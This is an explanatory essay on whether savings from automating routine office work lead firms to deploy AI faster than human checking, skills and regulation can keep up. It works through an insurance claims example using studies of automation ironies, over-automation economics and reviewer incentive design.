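# Does the commercial incentive to automate routine work push AI deployment ahead of oversight and skills?

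## The claim and the premises it rests on

Automation is the use of machines or computers to do tasks that people did before. Factories automated physical work first. From the 1970s, computers also took over much of the calculating and record-keeping done by bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators. Artificial intelligence (AI) that can produce text and computer code now also does tasks such as answering customers, summarising documents and drafting decisions. A firm that gives such a task to AI saves on wages almost immediately. But somebody still has to notice the AI's mistakes, and many researchers and officials fear that this checking is not keeping up with the use of AI.

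The claim is that the savings from automating routine work lead firms to deploy AI so quickly that the skills, attention and rules needed to supervise it safely can't keep up.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives perhaps the fullest recent version of the claim (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a person in all areas). In its model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience, which do not get cheaper in the same way. Past some point, it is in a firm's own interest to release unchecked work. Because the model is theoretical, it can show that the argument is consistent but not that this is happening.

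The claim contains five premises:

1. Firms gain more from automating routine work than everyone affected, the firms included, gains together.
2. Firms respond by deploying AI quickly.
3. Safe use of AI needs people who are able and willing to check it.
4. Automation weakens that ability and that attention.
5. Markets and rules do not correct the problem in time.

The conclusion depends on only three of these premises. The first is that firms deploy AI quickly, since otherwise deployment would not get ahead of oversight and skills. The second is that AI needs people to check it, because if it were safe unchecked, a shortage of people to check it would do no harm. The third is that markets and rules fail to correct the problem. If customers, courts or regulators made firms expand their checking along with their deployment, the gap would close before it did much damage.

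AI deployment can outgrow the people who check it even if they stay as skilled as they are today, because there are only so many of them. The premise that automation weakens people's skills strengthens the case, because the gap then widens both as deployment grows and as skills decline. Hiring more people may not close it if the new people can't do the work either.

The premise about gains is trickier. The prediction that firms will automate faster than their checkers can keep up requires only that automation is profitable for the firm, but the conclusion that they automate *too much* requires either that firms misjudge their own interest or that some cost falls on other people. Economists call such a cost an externality and have built it into models of over-automation. Even a firm with good foresight might let skills decline. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan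 and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose managers foresee the loss of skill but still cut back on practice, because a good automated checker makes human skill less valuable for as long as the checker works.

### The terms, in one insurance office

Suppose an insurer employs ten claims handlers, who each decide about twenty claims a day for water damage in people's homes. It buys an AI system that reads each claim, compares it with the policy and drafts a letter accepting or refusing it.

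Deciding an ordinary burst-pipe claim is a *routine task* because people do it often and in much the same way, so someone can specify its steps or its results. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, used a stricter test, under which a task was routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Their example of a task that failed was reading the scrawled handwriting on a personal cheque, and reading a claimant's handwritten letter would have failed too. The definition here includes results because today's systems learn from examples and do not need anyone to write the rules down. Catalini and colleagues therefore draw the line around whatever people can measure.

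*Deployment* starts when the drafts affect real claimants, so buying the licence or running a trial on old files does not count. *Augmentation* means a handler still decides each claim with the draft to consult, while *automation* means the system settles small claims with nobody involved. The distinction blurs when a handler approves every draft unread, because the work is then effectively automated even though it is officially augmentation.

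*Verification* is checking whether one particular draft is right, for example by opening the photographs and the policy. *Human oversight* is broader and means that a person monitors the system and has the skill, time and authority to notice an error and correct it. The European Union's AI Act requires this authority for systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, the overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system. Authority is easier to write into law than the rest of oversight. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents (programs that carry out many steps on their own), points out that a user can keep reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to the details that need judgement.

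Some offices already work this way. An opinion piece in Social Europe describes Norwegian newspapers that put AI-written summaries above their articles. In 2023 the largest of them, VG, published a summary reporting that the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot, when he had posed as a Viking for a photographer. Newsrooms kept the summaries but had an editor check them before publication. Whether this checking amounts to oversight depends on how many summaries the editor handles in a day and whether she still reads the articles.

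### Three ways of running ahead

At the insurer, the drafts save so much time that management takes on 1,000 claims a day with the same ten handlers. Each handler now has a hundred drafts to check in eight hours, or less than five minutes a draft. If a proper check takes twelve minutes, a handler can check forty and send the other sixty unchecked, or skim all hundred. Deployment has run ahead of *the people checking*. Catalini and colleagues treat the share of output that people have meaningfully checked as the quantity to watch, and here it is 40 per cent at best.

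Now suppose management hires enough handlers to give every draft its twelve minutes. Two years later, the experienced handlers have not decided a claim from scratch since the system arrived, and the newer ones never have. The insurer changes an exclusion for flood damage, and the system misapplies it. The handlers have time to catch the mistake but lack the knowledge, so deployment has run ahead of their skills.

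Deployment can also run ahead of *the law*, either because no rule covers the system yet or because the existing rule doesn't address the problem. Gan and Gan observe that the AI Act requires firms to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, but does not specify how those people are to stay competent once AI does the routine work. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, reproduces documents in which some companies acknowledge that AI has developed faster than the frameworks for governing it.

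The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, makes a similar division between psychological, structural and legal forces that compound one another. They may well compound, but it is useful to consider them separately because fixing one can leave the others unchanged. If Parliament required a handler's signature on every letter, the handlers would still have less than five minutes per draft.

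### Bainbridge and the operator who loses practice

The worry about skills is much older than AI in offices. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which focused on industrial process plants and included some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Her argument starts with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and tries to remove them from the plant. He automates whatever he knows how to automate, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody planned as a job. The operator has to watch the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call someone more experienced.

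Taking over from a machine requires practice. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so a once-experienced operator who has been watching a machine may now be an inexperienced one. The operator also usually has to take over when something has gone wrong in the plant that normal handling will not fix.

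The ability to diagnose a fault fades as well. People retrieve knowledge more easily the more they use it, and they learn to diagnose faults by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching alone is a poor substitute. Operators also need to know the plant's present state. Those who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to step in during an emergency doesn't have that time.

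Operators also struggle to monitor automated systems. Bainbridge cited laboratory research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Engineers therefore install alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Worse, the firm installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator. The operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

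Two consequences apply directly to AI. First, the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training people. Second, operators in 1983 had mostly run plants by hand before they monitored machines, and Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on those skills, which later generations of operators would not have.

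*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents with few reservations and summarizes it as "oversight degrades the overseer". *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) likewise treats the move from producing work to verifying it as a repeat of the same ironies. Errors are harder to notice in a claims office than in a plant, because trouble in a plant usually shows up on a gauge eventually, while a wrongly reasoned letter can read as smoothly as a sound one.

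Oversight is easier in an office in other respects. The half-hour limit applies to displays where very little happens, and a handler with a hundred drafts a day has plenty to review. She also doesn't have to act within seconds. Bainbridge concluded that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, and she recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Unlike a pilot in flight, an insurer can stop and hold its letters for an afternoon. Bainbridge's argument about lost skill therefore probably applies to office work better than her argument about failing vigilance, though she drew on a modest set of studies and did not measure how fast anyone's skill declined.

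She also proposed remedies, including a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. Both cost money, and she says little in her paper about why an employer would or would not pay for them.

Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) gives two motives for employers to reduce the skill a job requires. Splitting the job into simple parts lets them fill most of those parts with cheaper workers, and moving the planning from workers to managers gives managers control over how, and how fast, people work. On this view, employers profit from the loss of skill itself, although Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) cautions that Braverman thought it too simple to say that capitalism makes all work steadily more menial.

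### What would confirm or refute the claim

Fast deployment alone would not confirm the claim. An insurer that sends out five times as many AI-drafted letters may have hired five times as many checkers. It may have picked tasks that take almost no time to check. Catalini and colleagues themselves observe that the first widely adopted systems clustered around chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. Or the insurer's system may make so few mistakes that claimants are better off even with less checking.

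To find out which of these is true, the insurer could plant known errors among the drafts and record how many the handlers catch, audit a random sample of the letters sent, and have the handlers decide some claims without AI every few months. If the claim about AI deployment is right, we would expect the handlers' catch rate to fall as the volume of drafts rises, more wrong decisions to reach claimants, and nobody to step in for a good while. A steady catch rate would count against it. So would a falling catch rate if fewer wrong letters went out than before AI. This last result would also cast doubt on the premise that safe use needs human checkers, at least for burst pipes.

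The sessions without AI are included because people miss errors for different reasons. Gan and Gan distinguish losing track of the current situation, deferring to the machine (automation bias) and losing competence. With the AI switched off, a handler who only deferred to it should do well, but one who has lost the skill will not. According to Gan and Gan, existing studies in medicine and aviation find that people who routinely use automation perform worse without it, but none isolates whether a change in practice is the cause. They propose following the same people over time and linking records of the work those people still do themselves to repeated tests of what they can detect.

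Even then, money might not be the cause. One test is to compare firms that pay for their own AI's mistakes with firms whose mistakes fall on someone else. Catalini and colleagues predict a difference, with full automation coming last to finance and healthcare, where errors must be reported and someone has to answer for them. If both kinds of firm deployed AI equally far beyond their ability to check it, misjudgement would be a better explanation than incentive, and making firms pay for their errors would help less than supporters of the claim tend to hope.

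## Why firms may automate more than is good for everyone

When the insurer decides whether to use software to settle burst-pipe claims, it compares the price of the software with the wages it would save. It has no reason to count the losses to its former claims handlers or to the shops where they spent their wages. Usually this does little harm, because a firm that gets the same work done more cheaply frees people and money for something else. But economists have found several ways in which the firm's saving can be larger than the gain to society as a whole, and the first premise of the claim depends on them.

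### When a machine takes over a task

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo analyse this decision by treating production as a list of tasks. A firm assigns each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. For example, if a claims handler costs $30 an hour and settles three claims an hour, the firm automates if software can settle a claim for less than $10. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) ranks tasks by how large an advantage machines have over people, from greatest to least. Machines do every task up to a threshold in this ranking, and people do the rest. When machines get cheaper, the threshold shifts and machines take over more tasks.

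Automation takes tasks away from workers, which is called the displacement effect. But it also lowers the firm's costs, so its customers pay less and have money left to spend on things that other people make. New technology also creates new tasks that people do better than machines. According to *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), these tasks always raise both the demand for labour and labour's share of income. The paper attributes the slow growth of US employment over the preceding three decades to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth.

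The size of the saving therefore matters a great deal. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue, against the usual view, that the threat to workers comes from "so-so" automation, which displaces them while adding almost nothing to productivity, rather than from "brilliant" automation. Suppose software settles the 10-dollar claim for 1 dollar. The handler loses 10 dollars of income, but the firm has 9 dollars to pass on to customers or invest. If the software is so-so and costs 9.90 dollars, she loses the same 10 dollars and the firm saves 10 cents.

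The last task a firm automates tends to be so-so, since the firm stops where the machine and the worker cost about the same. Society would therefore lose very little by giving that task back to a person. Acemoglu and colleagues note an exception that seems important for AI. If firms have held back only because no machine could do a task, a new machine that can do it may save a lot from the first day. This may be true of an AI system that writes competent refusal letters when last year's systems could not.

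The two kinds are also hard to tell apart in advance. The economist Lawrence Katz, in a comment published with the tax paper, gave the example of self-driving long-haul lorries. They might save a haulage firm very little and put its drivers out of work, but they might also make transport so cheap and fast that perishable goods now sold only locally reach new markets, creating jobs in warehouses and local delivery.

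### Taxes that favour machines

If a machine and a worker cost nearly the same, a small difference in tax can decide which one a firm uses. Acemoglu and colleagues measured that difference for the United States. Their effective tax rate on labour, which is the full gap between what an employer pays for work and what the worker gains from it, was about 25.5 per cent, or 33.5 per cent including the benefits people lose when they take a job. The corresponding rate on the net return from equipment and software was about 20 per cent in 2000, 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform.

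Suppose the handler is willing to settle a claim for 10 dollars in take-home pay. With her pay taxed at 25.5 per cent, the insurer has to spend about 13.40 dollars for her to receive that much. Suppose software can do the same work with 11 dollars' worth of computing and programming, plus a few cents in tax. The insurer buys the software, even though it uses more resources than the handler did.

Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that the best US tax rates would be about 18 per cent on labour and 27 per cent on capital, based on their preferred estimates of how workers and investors respond to tax. Moving to those rates from the rates of the 2010s would shrink the range of automated tasks by 4.1 per cent and raise employment by 4.02 per cent. The welfare gain would equal only 0.38 per cent of consumption, because many of the extra workers would be giving up free time to do tasks that machines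 do about as cheaply.

About half of the fall in the tax on equipment and software came from rules that let firms deduct the cost of new equipment sooner. The 2017 reform let them deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they bought it, which is known as full expensing. That allowance began to shrink in 2023, but in July 2025 Congress restored it permanently for equipment bought after 19 January of that year. Under the formulas that Acemoglu and colleagues use, full expensing removes the tax on equipment that the owners of an unincorporated business buy with their own money. When a firm borrows to buy equipment, full expensing can turn the tax into a subsidy, because the firm also deducts the interest. The 2025 law should therefore bring the effective rate back to near its level after the 2017 reform.

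Full expensing probably matters less for AI in offices than it first appears. An insurer that rents its AI by monthly subscription already deducts the fee at once, just as it deducts wages. Full expensing helps the company that buys the chips and servers, and the insurer benefits only if that company lowers its prices. The tax on wages is the part of the bias that directly affects the insurer's choice.

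The size of the bias depends heavily on how much investors cut back when tax rises. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a 1 per cent increase in what investors keep after tax leads them to supply 0.65 per cent more capital, about the same as the response they assume for labour. The economist Eric Zwick, who also commented on the paper, pointed to other estimates of between 6 and 14 per cent. If those are closer to the truth, the best tax on capital would be far lower and much of the bias would disappear. Zwick still thought the general conclusion was better supported than the exact figures.

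Some evidence from US counties complicates this argument. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study by Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, who compared counties that stood to gain a lot from faster tax deductions with counties that stood to gain little. Investment rose by 3.3 per cent more in the first group and employment by 2 per cent more, with no difference in wages. If the tax break mainly helped machines replace people, we would expect employment to fall. However, Zwick cited another study in which firms that bought more equipment took on skilled workers and shed unskilled ones, so the average may hide some displacement of routine work.

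Think tanks have also criticised the argument. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* uses the example of grocery self-checkout machines to object that the argument ignores the other useful work cashiers can do when they no longer have to run the till. This is only partly fair, because workers in the model do move to other tasks, although its basic version doesn't include new ones. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2020) disputed the comparison of tax rates itself in its criticism of a related report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and argued that higher taxes on machinery would hold back wages.

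The US tax system probably encourages firms to choose machines over workers, but the evidence does not establish that this has eliminated many jobs.

### Well-paid jobs and workers who cannot borrow

Even with perfect taxes, a worker can cost her employer more than she costs society. Some jobs pay more than the person could earn elsewhere, perhaps because of a union, or because the employer pays extra so that people work hard and stay. Economists call the extra pay a rent. Suppose an insurer pays a senior handler 40 dollars an hour, and her next-best job would pay 30. Replacing her with a machine that costs 35 dollars an hour saves the insurer 5 dollars an hour, but she loses 10. Together they are 5 dollars an hour worse off, because the insurer uses 35 dollars' worth of machinery to free up 30 dollars' worth of labour.

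Acemoglu and Restrepo call this rent dissipation in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*. The firm saves most where the rent is largest, so it has a reason to automate those jobs first, even if the machine is no better at them than at others. The size of the problem depends on how much of a high wage is rent rather than payment for scarce skill, which an outsider can't easily see. Katz pointed out that American workers have lost a good deal of bargaining power in recent decades, which would leave them with less rent to lose.

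Beraja and Zorzi (2025), in *Inefficient Automation*, start with workers who lose their jobs to automation. These workers have low incomes while they look for or train for other work. If they could borrow against their future earnings, they could spread the loss over many years. Many can't, so a dollar this year is worth much more to them than a dollar in five years. The firm's investors have enough cash to wait for their returns. The firm therefore automates at a pace that suits people with savings, and displaced workers bear the losses when they are shortest of money.

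Slower automation would raise wages now but give up some output later, and workers who cannot borrow would welcome that trade. The argument depends on workers having difficulty borrowing, not on a desire to redistribute from rich to poor, and it would no longer hold if displaced workers had generous enough insurance. The same automation would do less damage if it were spread over more years.

### Wages that come back as sales

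In the most recent of these models, from Falk and Tsoukalas's *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026), identical firms employ workers who spend part of their pay on what the firms sell. When one firm automates a worker's job, every firm loses some sales.

Suppose a task pays a wage of 1 and AI can do it for 0.3. A firm that automates the task saves the difference of 0.7, which is s in the model. The worker loses her wage of 1. If she recovers 30 per cent of it through another job or benefits, her income falls by 0.7. If she would have spent half of that lost income with these firms, their combined sales fall by 0.35. This lost demand is ℓ.

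Customers divide their spending equally among N firms. The firm that automated the task keeps the whole saving s but bears only 1/N of the lost sales ℓ, and its rivals bear the rest. With ten firms, it saves 0.7 and loses 0.035 in sales.

Something has to stop firms from automating everything at once, and in the model it is friction. The easiest tasks to hand over go first and each further task is harder to fit in, so that the cost of automating one more task is k times the share α that the firm has already automated. The firm carries on until this cost equals its net gain:

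kα = s − ℓ/N, which gives α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

If all the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of sales and stop sooner, at α = (s − ℓ)/k. The difference between the two is the over-automation:

ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k.

The table below shows the results for k = 1. The last column gives the change in each firm's profit, compared with no automation, as a share of its original wage bill.

| Firms in the market | Share of tasks automated | Gain in each firm's profit |
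|---|---|---|
| One, or all deciding together | 35% | 6.1% |
| Two | 52.5% | 4.6% |
| Ten | 66.5% | 1.2% |
| Very many | 70% | 0% |

When very many firms compete, each cuts its costs by automating, but lower sales and the cost of integrating the AI cancel the entire saving. Workers are also worse off than if the firms had decided jointly, because twice as many lose their tasks.

The firms' managers may fully understand all this. The formula for α depends on the number of firms, but not on what the other firms do. A firm that holds back still loses sales when its rivals lay people off, and it also pays higher wages. In a harsher case, suppose there are two firms and no friction, and each automated task saves a firm 0.4 but reduces demand by 0.6, split equally between the two firms. Automating a task gains a firm 0.4 and costs it 0.3 in sales, so it automates everything. When its rival does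 the same, each firm loses 0.6 in sales and ends up 0.2 per task worse off than if neither had automated, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

An agreement among firms to automate less would be hard to sustain. If five of the ten firms in the table chose their level of automation jointly, they would automate 52.5 per cent of their tasks, while the other five would stay at 66.5 per cent. Each member would then do better by breaking the agreement, and the others would have trouble finding out, because outsiders can't easily see how much of a firm's work AI does. Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation would fully remove the incentive to automate too much.

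### How much demand would firms lose?

The logic holds, given the assumptions. Whether it matters in practice depends mostly on ℓ, and Falk and Tsoukalas do not estimate it.

Figures from elsewhere allow a rough estimate. Acemoglu and colleagues reviewed studies of Americans who had lost their jobs. In most of the studies, the lasting loss of earnings was between 5 and 25 per cent, a range with a midpoint of 15. If displaced workers lose 15 per cent of their pay instead of 70, and still spend half their income with the firms, then ℓ is 0.075. The jointly best share of automation rises to 62.5 per cent, and ten competing firms automate about 69 per cent. The excess is under 7 percentage points, compared with 31.5 in the table.

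That figure could easily be too low. People lose more in the first years after a layoff than later, and one of the studies found that lasting losses were twice as large for people who lost their jobs in a recession. If many firms replaced staff with AI at the same time, finding a new job might be at least as hard as in a recession. The assumption that workers spend half their income in one industry is too high for home insurance, but too low for the economy as a whole. Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with many industries would show a bigger problem, because layoffs in one reduce sales in the others.

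The basic model leaves out how owners spend or save their profits, but Falk and Tsoukalas add this in an extension. If owners spent half their profits in the same market, automation by ten firms in the original example would fall only from 66.5 to 63.6 per cent. The basic model also holds wages fixed. If wages fall as people lose work, automation saves less and firms do less of it, but each firm still ignores most of the harm it causes. Wages would have to fall nearly to the cost of AI to stop automation altogether. Letting new firms enter the market does not remove the excess automation either.

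Prices are a more serious difficulty. The economist Brian Albrecht's *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* responds to a different piece, a Citrini Research scenario in which layoffs and falling spending reinforce each other with "no natural brake". Albrecht replies that prices are the brake, because when firms can supply more, prices fall and people buy more. He also points out that an economy's output cannot keep growing while every kind of spending on it shrinks.

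In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, prices fall. An automated task produces as much as a human one, so firms make the same quantity of goods as before and sell it for less money. Part of what the firms lose goes to their customers as lower prices, but the model's measure of welfare counts only the money that owners and workers receive. The same problem affects the paper's result that better AI makes excess automation worse. Each firm hopes that better AI will win it customers from its rivals, but when all of them try, none gains any. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that people can still buy more with each dollar in this case, and that their measure doesn't count this. The finding that everyone loses is therefore about money incomes, and some people, particularly those who keep their jobs, could be better off.

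A forecast described by ProMarket similarly predicts falling prices and about $2 trillion of extra output in the long run, but also the loss of about 20 million American jobs.

New tasks could reverse the result. If displaced workers moved into jobs that paid 20 per cent more than their old ones, automation would add to sales, but most of the benefit would go to rivals, so firms would automate too little. Ten firms would stop at 71 per cent, when 80 per cent would be best for them jointly. Falk and Tsoukalas accept this, but reply that past displacement has consistently left workers with lower earnings. That is true of the people who lost their jobs, but it is a weaker guide to total spending, because other people may fill the new jobs that the technology creates.

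Little criticism of the paper has been published. Forward Future's newsletter article *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* disputes the paper's treatment of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone. In the model, UBI raises spending but does not help people replace lost wages. The article argues that it would, because people with a secure income can afford to retrain, start a business or wait for a better job. It also objects that the model treats AI-made and human-made things as identical, when people with money to spare may choose to pay for a live band. Both are reasonable points about how much income displaced workers recover, but the article does not quantify either.

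There is little sign yet that firms are caught in this trap. If they were, profits would fall while firms laid off large numbers of people, and Falk and Tsoukalas say that this would take more and faster displacement than has happened so far. The payments company Block laid off nearly half its staff in February 2026, and its co-founder Jack Dorsey predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year. The economist Claudia Sahm disagreed, arguing in *Jack Dorsey Is Wrong, Pro-Worker AI Is Possible* (2026) that Block is not representative of the tens of millions of businesses in the United States. David George, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, went further and called the "AI job apocalypse" a "complete fantasy" (Fortune, 2026), but his firm invests in AI companies.

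The reasons for expecting some over-automation are therefore credible, and they do not all depend on the same assumptions. No one knows how large the excess is. For AI in particular, it could be close to zero, or firms could even automate too little if the technology creates enough well-paid work.

### Over-automation with nothing to check

All of these models are about wages, jobs and spending. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, AI does each task at least as well as a person and makes no mistakes, so nobody has to check its work. Firms still automate too much. An insurer could therefore automate far too much by this measure and still check every claim.

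The tax on labour can affect oversight, because the person who checks the drafts is an employee. If checking costs the insurer 13.40 dollars when the handler would do it for 10, the insurer has a reason to check less, or to buy a second AI system to check the first. Rents may add to the pressure. The handlers best able to spot a subtle mistake are likely to be senior, and if part of their high pay is rent, cutting their hours saves the insurer more than it saves society.

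## Why human checking gets harder to pay for as AI improves

An insurer that employs enough handlers to check every draft still has to get them to do it. It can see that a handler approved a letter, but not whether she compared it with the photographs first. Paying her for correct letters gives her little reason to check when the AI is nearly always right, because she would earn nearly as much without looking. The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described this problem in 2025 and named it the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable.

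### The price of a careful look

Suppose a handler would want at least $2 extra to check a draft letter properly rather than approve it unread. A proper check catches every error. The insurer pays her a bonus for each letter that turns out to be correct and nothing for a wrong one, and it can't fine her.

If the AI gets one draft in ten wrong, a handler who checks always earns the bonus, while one who never checks earns it nine times in ten. Checking raises her expected pay by a tenth of the bonus, so the bonus must be at least $20 to cover her $2 of effort. It must be at least $200 if the AI gets one draft in a hundred wrong, and $2,000 if it gets one in a thousand wrong.

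Now suppose that every wrong letter does $100,000 of harm and that the insurer has to pay for all of it.

| AI error rate | Bonus needed per letter | Expected harm from an unchecked letter | What the insurer does | Wrong letters sent per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 | $10,000 | Pays for checks | 0 |
| 1% | $200 | $1,000 | Pays for checks | 0 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $100 | Sends letters unchecked | 10 |

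At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a check takes $2 of effort and prevents $100 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. The insurer drops it anyway, because it would have to pay $2,000 to avoid an expected loss of $100. Only $2 of that payment would be a cost to society, because the other $1,998 would be a transfer from the insurer to the handler.

The insurer might even prefer the worst of the three systems, because it spends $20 a letter on bonuses with the 10 per cent system but loses an average of $100 a letter to errors with the 0.1 per cent system. The Wharton summary lists this among three ways a rational firm may respond to the paradox: choose less reliable AI to keep people engaged, limit or delay its use of advanced AI, or rely on the AI entirely and accept occasional failures. Only the last puts deployment ahead of oversight, so the paradox does not always support the claim that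 AI deployment is outpacing human checking.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. Their reviewer chooses how much effort *e* to make, at a cost of c(e), and has a chance q(e) of catching an error if there is one. The AI is wrong with probability p. The final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses it, so it is right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). If she earns R for each right answer, she adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it earns:

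R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here q′(e) is the extra chance of catching an error from a little more effort, and c′(e) is the extra cost. Because p multiplies the reward, R has to grow as p shrinks. Yin and colleagues assume that the reviewer is risk-neutral (she values a one-in-ten chance of $20 as much as a certain $2) and that her pay is linear in accuracy, as with a fixed sum per correct answer. Under these assumptions, the expected pay needed to sustain a given level of effort is at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on that level. In the insurer's case, C is $2.

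Random audits do not solve this problem. If the insurer audits one letter in ten and pays bonuses only on those, each bonus has to be ten times as large.

### Fines, batches and predictable mistakes

The $2,000 figure depends heavily on the rule that pay cannot be negative. If the insurer could pay slightly more than $2 a letter and fine the handler $2,000 for each wrong letter, she would check everything and never pay the fine. But few employees would accept such a contract or could afford the fine.

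A more practical option is to judge many letters together, for example by paying the handler one large bonus if all of her next 1,000 letters are correct and no bonus otherwise. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a handler who checks nothing has a 63 per cent chance of letting at least one error through. A bonus of about $3,160, or $3.16 a letter, is enough to make checking all 1,000 worthwhile for her.

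Yin and colleagues also prove that under any payment rule based on accuracy, including rules like this one, the pay needed grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. The minimum they prove grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, so it triples as the error rate falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, whereas C/p becomes a hundred times larger. However, their proof assumes the payment rule stays fixed as the error rate changes, and an insurer could instead make its batches bigger as its AI improved. At an error rate of 0.01 per cent, it would need batches of about 10,000 letters, or five months' work for a handler who approves a hundred a day.

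With batches, the insurer has to find out about every wrong letter, and a handler who learns of an early mistake has nothing left to lose for the rest of the batch. Still, an ordinary salaried job is a bit like a very large batch, because someone can lose the whole job over a serious mistake. So the paradox is probably much weaker for permanent staff than the $2,000 figure suggests, and stronger for people who are paid by the item and soon move on.

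Checking also gets cheaper if people know where the AI tends to fail. Suppose all of the AI's errors fall in the 2 per cent of claims that involve flooding. An overall error rate of 0.1 per cent then means 5 per cent on flood claims and zero on the rest. The insurer needs to pay a bonus of just $40 on flood claims and nothing on the others, an average of 80 cents per letter. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to let AI take a task as a "third skill", alongside reviewing its output and fixing it. But somebody has to discover the pattern of errors first, and it may change when the insurer updates the system.

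### Planting errors on purpose

Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for catching errors the firm has planted. Suppose the insurer picks 2 per cent of claims at random, replaces the AI's draft with a wrong one, and pays $100 for each planted error a handler catches. Every check gives her a 2 per cent chance of $100, which is worth $2 and just covers her effort. The scheme costs the insurer about $2 a letter plus the expense of preparing the planted drafts, and this stays the same however rarely the AI errs. In 1,000 claims, she would see about twenty planted errors and one real one, and as long as she can't tell them apart, she has to look for both.

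The scheme depends on her not recognising the planted drafts. If she could always recognise them, she would check those and approve the rest unread. If she only suspects which drafts are planted, the scheme still works but costs more. For example, if she thinks an ordinary-looking draft has a 0.5 per cent chance of being planted, the bonus has to rise from $100 to $400.

The most convincing planted error is a real one that the AI made earlier and somebody corrected. But a very reliable AI makes few mistakes to reuse, and a new version may make different ones. Invented errors are easier to produce in bulk, but handlers may learn to recognize them. If most are wrong names and dates, handlers will check names and dates and skip the reasoning. The insurer also has to know the right answer to each planted claim and stop the wrong letter from going out if the handler misses the error.

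Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on data from an opinion survey and protein research. For the same statistical precision, it cost about 80 per cent less than existing methods on the survey data and about 70 per cent less on the protein data. However, the reviewers were simulated and responded to bonuses as the theory assumes. Real handlers might resent the tests, or might no longer know enough to spot a subtle error whatever the bonus.

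### When a firm would rather not check

Planted errors help an insurer that wants its letters checked. Catalini and colleagues consider whether a firm would want this in the first place. In their model, firms automate a task once the cost of doing so falls below the wage. The cost to verify the result is:

checker's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ checker's experience

A programmer learns within milliseconds whether code compiles, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often foresee the result. But experts also charge more, and if their wages rise faster than their speed, checking gets more expensive. Firms check a task when the cost is within their verification budget, the most they will pay for safety on that task.

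Catalini and colleagues' formula seems too crude for office work. It counts the whole wait until an error surfaces, because someone is answerable for the error until then. That suits investing better than claims handling, where a court might take three years to rule that a refusal letter was wrong, but a handler with the policy in front of her could see it in twelve minutes.

The two costs divide work into four zones. The examples from insurance are illustrations.

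| | Checking is affordable | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper than a person** | Safe industrial zone: letters about burst pipes | Runaway risk zone: pricing cover for floods decades away |
| **A person is cheaper than AI** | Human artisan zone: inspecting a damaged loft | Pure tacit zone: deciding whether to enter a new market |

As computing gets cheaper, AI becomes the cheaper option for more tasks, while a shortage of experienced checkers reduces the number of tasks firms can afford to check. Suppose AI is the cheaper option for 30 per cent of tasks, and firms can afford to check 40 per cent. People could then check everything the AI does. If AI becomes cheaper for 90 per cent of tasks and firms can still afford to check only 40 per cent, they will automate at least 50 per cent of all tasks without the money to check them.

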